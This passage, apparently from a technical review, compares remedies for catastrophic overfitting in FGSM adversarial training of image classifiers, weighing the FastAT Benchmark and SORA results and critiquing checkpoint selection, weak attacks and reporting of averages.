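These results do not show that FGSM fine-tuning is safe for every pretrained network, because the starting weights were already robust and most pretrained networks have had only standard training. Mehouachi and Jabari describe the 2022 ImageNet runs of de Jorge and colleagues as fine-tuning from pretrained weights. If so, plain FGSM collapsed at 6/255 despite pretraining. Zhao and Bagchi also report accuracy from the best epoch of each run, which can hide a later decline.

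For comparison, Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech256 with FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD fell almost to zero. That network differed from the others in architecture as well as starting weights, so part of their stability may come from using transformers.

### Network size and vision transformers

Catastrophic overfitting can occur in very small networks, including Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network and LeNet+, a convolutional network that Vivek and Babu trained on handwritten digits. Large networks are often harder to stabilise, as N-FGSM's results with a wide network at 26/255 showed.

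Remedies also need new settings when the network changes. De Jorge and colleagues had to increase GradAlign's weight to prevent collapse in a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. They found no competitive setting for that network on SVHN at 6/255 and above, where some or all runs with each setting they tried ended close to a constant classifier. They conclude only that GradAlign may need more tuning there.

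Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Reports disagree on whether they collapse. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) describes plain FGSM training of vision transformers without catastrophic overfitting. *Blacksmith* (2023), however, reports that remedies designed for convolutional networks performed poorly on transformers. Its method randomly uses either FGSM or two-step PGD during training. To save time, it computes the PGD attack using only the first half of the network's layers. The method prevented collapse and matched two-step PGD training.

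Results from *SORA* suggest the dataset may explain some of the disagreement. The table shows results for ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, after plain FGSM training.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.04% | 25.41% | 25.39% | 21.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.01% | 11.37% | 11.31% | 8.28% |
| PathMNIST | 56.96% | 82.40% | 8.15% | 8.02% |

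On the two CIFAR datasets, accuracy was nearly the same under FGSM and PGD, so the one-step attack was still effective. On PathMNIST, the transformer was far more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones but had little robustness to PGD, which is the usual pattern of catastrophic overfitting.

The transformer may also have been stable on CIFAR-10 because it had learned so little. Its clean accuracy of 38% is less than half of what FGSM-trained ResNets reach, and networks often collapse only after becoming fairly accurate. Zhao and Bagchi also had trouble training a transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, reaching a training accuracy of barely 26% after 40 epochs. A fair test of the architecture would compare transformers and ResNets at similar clean accuracy.

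### Long schedules and other tasks

Longer training increases the risk of catastrophic overfitting. Random-start FGSM and GradAlign both avoided it in 30-epoch runs at perturbation budgets where longer runs failed, so a remedy needs testing at the full training length, with the intended network and perturbation budget.

These experiments all used image classifiers, so they do not show how often one-step adversarial training collapses in models for text, speech or control, where the inputs and allowed changes can be very different.

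## Which remedies hold up when tested under the same conditions?

Published scores for different remedies are hard to compare because each research group chose its own network, schedule and evaluation. Two comparisons from 2026 trained many methods under the same conditions. At a budget of 8/255 on standard datasets, the best single-step methods come within a point of multi-step training and take less than half the time. But most methods fail with some other dataset, network or budget.

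### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao argue that public leaderboards cannot show which training algorithm is best, because their top entries also differ in network size, training length and the use of synthetic images. Their FastAT Benchmark, published in April 2026, holds these factors constant. It reimplements more than twenty methods in one codebase and allows no extra data. Each method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet. Training lasts 100 epochs at ε = 8/255 and is repeated with three random seeds.

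The benchmark also applies label smoothing of 0.4 and a moving average of the weights to the methods. Pan and Yao hold back 1,000 training images (2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet) for validation and keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images. The table shows average AutoAttack accuracy and training time for eleven methods.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, Tiny-ImageNet |
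|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 | 28,573 |
| NuAT (output penalty) | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 | 15,309 |
| LIET (class patterns as starts) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI (earlier perturbations as starts) | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 | 11,200 |
| FGSM-RS-CS (penalty on jumps in the loss) | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 1,824 | 10,000 |
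| GradAlign (gradient penalty) | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM (strong noise) | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 | 8,163 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 | 28,575 |
| FGSM-RS (random start) | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 | 8,129 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 | 8,109 |
| ELLE (linearity penalty) | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 2,943 | 19,270 |

On CIFAR-10, NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI score within 0.21 points of each other, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.18 points, so their order means little. LIET and FGSM-PGI are more dependable than NuAT because neither falls more than 0.7 points behind weight-averaged PGD training on any of the datasets. LIET beats it by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but PGD runs vary by more than that.

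The leading methods also protect largely the same images. Pan compared which of 500 validation images resisted AutoAttack in 16 networks that had not collapsed. Agreement between the networks averaged 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Much of this agreement reflects how hard the images are in general, since a ranking based on clean images gave 0.79. A collapsed network scored 0.39.

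### How much comes from the shared ingredients?

Pan and Yao conclude that single-step training can match or surpass PGD training, but how far this holds depends on which of their PGD results is used for comparison. They say they apply weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. PGD training is 6.2 points more robust on CIFAR-10 with averaging than without, a larger gap than the one between N-FGSM and LIET, and averaging adds almost no training time.

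PGD training with averaging is the fairer baseline because the single-step methods also use averaging. Against that baseline, the benchmark supports only the conclusion that a few single-step methods come close at this budget while taking about 40% as long.

The leading methods also differ in accuracy on clean (unmodified) images. On CIFAR-100, LIET classified 50.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 56.6% for FGSM-PGI and 57.6% for weight-averaged PGD training. LIET beat FGSM-PGI by 0.35 points under AutoAttack but was about six points less accurate on clean images, so many users would prefer FGSM-PGI on that dataset.

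GAT, which penalises changes in the network's output, shows the opposite pattern. It did well on CIFAR-10, with 85.1% clean accuracy and 49.2% under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet its clean accuracy was still among the highest, at 57.3%, but it scored only 11.3% under AutoAttack, less than plain FGSM training.

### One failed run behind an average

ELLE's average of 32.46% on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 25.27, so it does not describe a typical run. Suppose two runs scored a and the third scored b. Then

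average = (2a + b) / 3 and sample standard deviation = (a − b) / √3

Solving these equations gives a ≈ 47% for the two successful runs and b ≈ 3% for the worst run. The two successful runs may have scored differently, but unless one of them exceeded 50%, the worst run must have scored between 3% and 4%. ELLE was therefore competitive with GradAlign in two runs but failed in the third.

The same calculation for the other attacks suggests that the failed network scored about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50. These figures are inferred from averages, but they would explain how a network with almost no robustness passed a checkpoint test based on PGD-10.

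The benchmark's second strong test, the CR attack, would also have been too lenient. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) introduced this attack, which lets the perturbation temporarily exceed the budget during the search before bringing it back inside. In tests on 105 robust models, it succeeded more often than AutoAttack and took far less time on forward and backward passes. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, the two attacks agree to within 0.2 points for every method except ELLE. For ELLE, CR gives an average of 39.77%, seven points above AutoAttack. That average puts the failed run at about 25% under CR. CR is a useful quick test, but it can miss catastrophic overfitting.

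N-AAER, which combines strong noise with a penalty on failed attacks, has a similar problem on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao leave it out of their table for that dataset, but Pan later reported 8.74 ± 11.65 from the released runs. Because the standard deviation is larger than the average, at least one run must have scored about 2% or less.

### Is NuAT's failure a matter of settings?

NuAT is the best single-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100, where it scores below even plain FGSM. The likely reason is its penalty weight, which has to be lower for datasets with more classes.

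*SORA*, the other comparison from 2026, used a lower weight for NuAT. With that weight, NuAT reached 22.19% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, the highest score of any single-step method with the same type of network. Its poor CIFAR-100 result in the benchmark was therefore probably due more to tuning than to the method. On Tiny-ImageNet, NuAT scored only 2.39% with a ResNet-18, even with the lower weight.

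Comparing methods under identical training conditions can be unfair, because a method may need its own penalty weight or learning rate to work well, and label smoothing may help some methods more than others. But if researchers tune each method separately, the comparison has to include the time that tuning takes.

### How checkpoint selection hides a collapse

Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% for robustness on CIFAR-10, but all three runs collapsed around epoch 20 when Pan retrained the method under the same protocol. Checkpoint selection evidently kept averaged weights from before the collapse damaged them. The selected network's clean accuracy of 69.2% also suggests that it had not finished learning. In *SORA*'s comparison, plain FGSM scored 0.00% on CIFAR-10 with all four convolutional networks.

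The rescue helps anyone who only wants a usable network, but it removes most of the evidence about whether a method prevents catastrophic overfitting.

Selection also makes the standard deviation a poor measure of stability, though Pan and Yao use it as one. Runs that collapse at about the same time leave similar checkpoints, so their standard deviation can be low even though they all failed. Plain FGSM has a standard deviation of only 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.33 for FGSM-RS.

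Checkpoint selection can keep a collapsed network. In one of Pan's experiments, the selected network had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images but about 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its training attack and a PGD direction was only 0.06, so multiplying the selection score by that cosine would have ruled it out. This correction would not catch every failure. In another failed run, the cosine stayed at 0.85 and validation accuracy remained high, while robustness on the test images disappeared.

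### PGD scores change the ranking

On CIFAR-10, LIET reaches 55.97% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 54.17% for multi-step PGD training with weight averaging. Under AutoAttack, LIET's accuracy drops by 6.0 points and PGD training's by 3.7, which puts PGD training ahead. A paper that reported only the PGD results would therefore show LIET ahead by almost two points.

SSAT, which tests several step lengths for each image, loses much more, dropping from 51.46% to 38.33%, close to the score of plain FGSM. In the original experiments by Kim and colleagues, the corresponding gap was less than two points. The larger gap in the benchmark may come from label smoothing, weight averaging or checkpoint selection, none of which SSAT was designed around. With a gap this large, its PGD score is a poor guide to how it compares with the other methods.

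### Time and memory

GradAlign is the clearest example of a fast method losing its speed advantage. On CIFAR-10 it takes a fifth less time than PGD training, but on Tiny-ImageNet it takes 26% longer and is less robust than the weight-averaged version.

Differences of a few percent in training time on CIFAR-10 are probably timing noise. FGSM-RS-CS adds a penalty to the same attack as FGSM-RS, so it should take longer to train. It took 23% longer on Tiny-ImageNet but finished sooner than FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10.

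This affects Pan and Yao's list of Pareto-optimal methods, meaning those that no other method beats on both time and AutoAttack accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain FGSM is on the list because it finished 54 seconds before N-FGSM in a run of more than two hours, although N-FGSM was almost four points more robust.

Memory rules out some methods more firmly than time does. On Tiny-ImageNet, the peak use was:

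| Training | GPU memory |
|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 4.61 GB |
| NuAT | 6.58 GB |
| ELLE | 8.85 GB |
| FGSM-PCO | 13.84 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 18.57 GB |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 21.21 GB |

The last three store perturbations or attacked images for the whole training set. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images with 12,288 values each, so one copy in single precision takes about 4.9 GB, and these methods may keep more than one. Their memory use grows with the dataset, whereas LIET stores only one pattern per class. This makes LIET the easier choice on large datasets, where it is about as robust as FGSM-PGI. A user with enough system memory could keep the copies there instead of on the GPU, but would have to move them back and forth.

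### More networks and medical images

*SORA* tests fewer methods than the benchmark but more networks and datasets. Its datasets include two of medical images, PathMNIST and TissueMNIST, on which nobody had tuned the older methods. The table gives average AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 over three seeds. All columns use ResNet-18 except the second, which uses a much wider network.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
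|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 14.15% | 0.00% | 1.50% | 0.06% |
| NuAT | 18.60% | 7.13% | 4.40% | 9.94% |
| ZeroGrad | 42.61% | 0.00% | 1.28% | 0.01% |
| GradAlign | 42.49% | 43.63% | 0.72% | 2.78% |
| ELLE | 40.33% | 16.89% | 36.22% | 46.92% |
| MultiGrad | 43.33% | 43.85% | 29.15% | 47.61% |
| N-FGSM | 43.96% | 45.26% | 9.15% | 48.40% |
| SORA | 43.97% | 44.96% | 38.94% | 47.36% |
| PGD with two steps | 42.24% | 42.69% | 42.36% | 47.15% |
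| PGD with ten steps | 46.46% | 47.17% | 48.41% | 48.66% |

Small changes in the network can determine whether a method works. The FGSM-RS result on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 20.01, which is consistent with two runs at zero and one at about 42%. With a PreActResNet-18, which differs from the first network mainly in the order of operations within its blocks, FGSM-RS averaged 42.48% and varied little.

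NuAT shows the same sensitivity. It scored 45.90% with the PreActResNet-18, the best single-step result for that network, but 18.60% with the ResNet-18. NuAT's benchmark score with a ResNet-18 is 50.10%. Weight averaging and checkpoint selection may account for much of the difference, so that score does not establish that NuAT trains reliably.

ELLE's failure on the wide network may have a different cause. *SORA* reports that ELLE's penalty values often grew too large for the computer to represent, which made training fail. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had trained a wide network with ELLE for 200 epochs without collapse, so the low score may be due to the implementation or settings.

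SORA and MultiGrad are the only single-step methods in the table that keep substantial robustness in all four columns. SORA's advantage comes almost entirely from PathMNIST, where it leads MultiGrad by nearly ten points. In the other three columns, N-FGSM does as well as SORA or slightly better. On Tiny-ImageNet with the wide network, SORA's robust accuracy was 14.31% and N-FGSM's was 16.58%, although SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher.

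Two-step PGD also works in every column, and it beats all the single-step methods on PathMNIST with each of the four networks tested. It needs about 50% more computation than N-FGSM. For an unfamiliar dataset at this budget, using it may be less work than finding out which single-step method is safe. Pan and Yao's benchmark omits two-step PGD, the most obvious rival to its fast methods.

*SORA*'s figures also need some caution. For AAER on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reports an average accuracy of 43.96% under AutoAttack but 33.03% on clean images, which cannot both describe the same networks.

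### What neither comparison settles

*SORA*'s result tables leave out the benchmark's winners, LIET and FGSM-PGI, and the benchmark predates SORA. N-FGSM appears in both, so it allows a rough comparison. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, LIET beat N-FGSM by 2.2 points in the benchmark, while SORA tied with N-FGSM in its own tables. This suggests that LIET is more robust than SORA on that dataset, but nobody has shown whether LIET works on medical images.

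The benchmark tests only one budget, 8/255, and its ranking probably does not carry over to larger ones. FGSM-PGI is among the benchmark's best methods but collapsed at 16/255 in the LIET experiments, while N-FGSM, which ranks in the middle, stayed robust. In a smaller test at 16/255 in *SORA*, N-FGSM kept 29.23% accuracy under PGD-10 and MultiGrad fell to zero.

The benchmark also uses networks that are small by current standards and images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels, so it provides no evidence about full-size ImageNet or large transformers.

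Both research teams have a stake in the results. Pan is the first author of LIET, the three FGSM-UAP variants and the CR attack, and Yao is a co-author of all of them. One of SORA's creators also helped develop ZeroGrad and MultiGrad. Their conclusions are not obviously biased, since Pan and Yao rank NuAT and FGSM-PGI level with LIET on CIFAR-10, and *SORA* reports complete failures for ZeroGrad. Less obviously, designers may favor their own methods because they understand them best and choose a protocol similar to the one used during development. Pan and Yao have released their code, so other groups can check for this by changing the shared settings.

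The same caution applies to Pan's later weight-reset method, which scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10. Pan compared it with the benchmark's published scores and chose its penalty weights separately for each dataset.

### How to test a new remedy

Three successful runs are too few to show that a method prevents collapse, since a method that failed 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 successful runs with no failures. For LIET on CIFAR-10, 29 runs would take about 21 hours at the benchmark's training speed, which is feasible for at least one main setting.

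Researchers should publish each run's score and the number of collapses, because an average and standard deviation can hide both. Pan's definition of a collapse is easy to apply to saved training curves. PGD-10 accuracy on validation images must drop by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. The definition misses slow declines and networks whose robustness PGD-10 also overestimates, so the final evaluation still needs AutoAttack.

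The final checkpoint matters as much as the best one, and Zhao and colleagues report both in their 2026 comparison at 8/255. GAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 47.68% at its best checkpoint to 47.08% at the end of 110 epochs, which rules out a late collapse. If training keeps a weight average, the current weights need a separate test because they usually fail before the average does.

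A convincing test would also train at several perturbation budgets, such as 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, for the full intended number of epochs. It would include a wide network and a dataset not used to choose the settings. N-FGSM and two-step PGD make good baselines because they are simple and often hard to beat. The test should allow weight averaging for every method, including PGD training, or for none.

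Reported training time should include the search for settings. Three LIET runs on CIFAR-10 take longer than one run of weight-averaged PGD training, so even a short search can cancel out the time that a single-step method saves.
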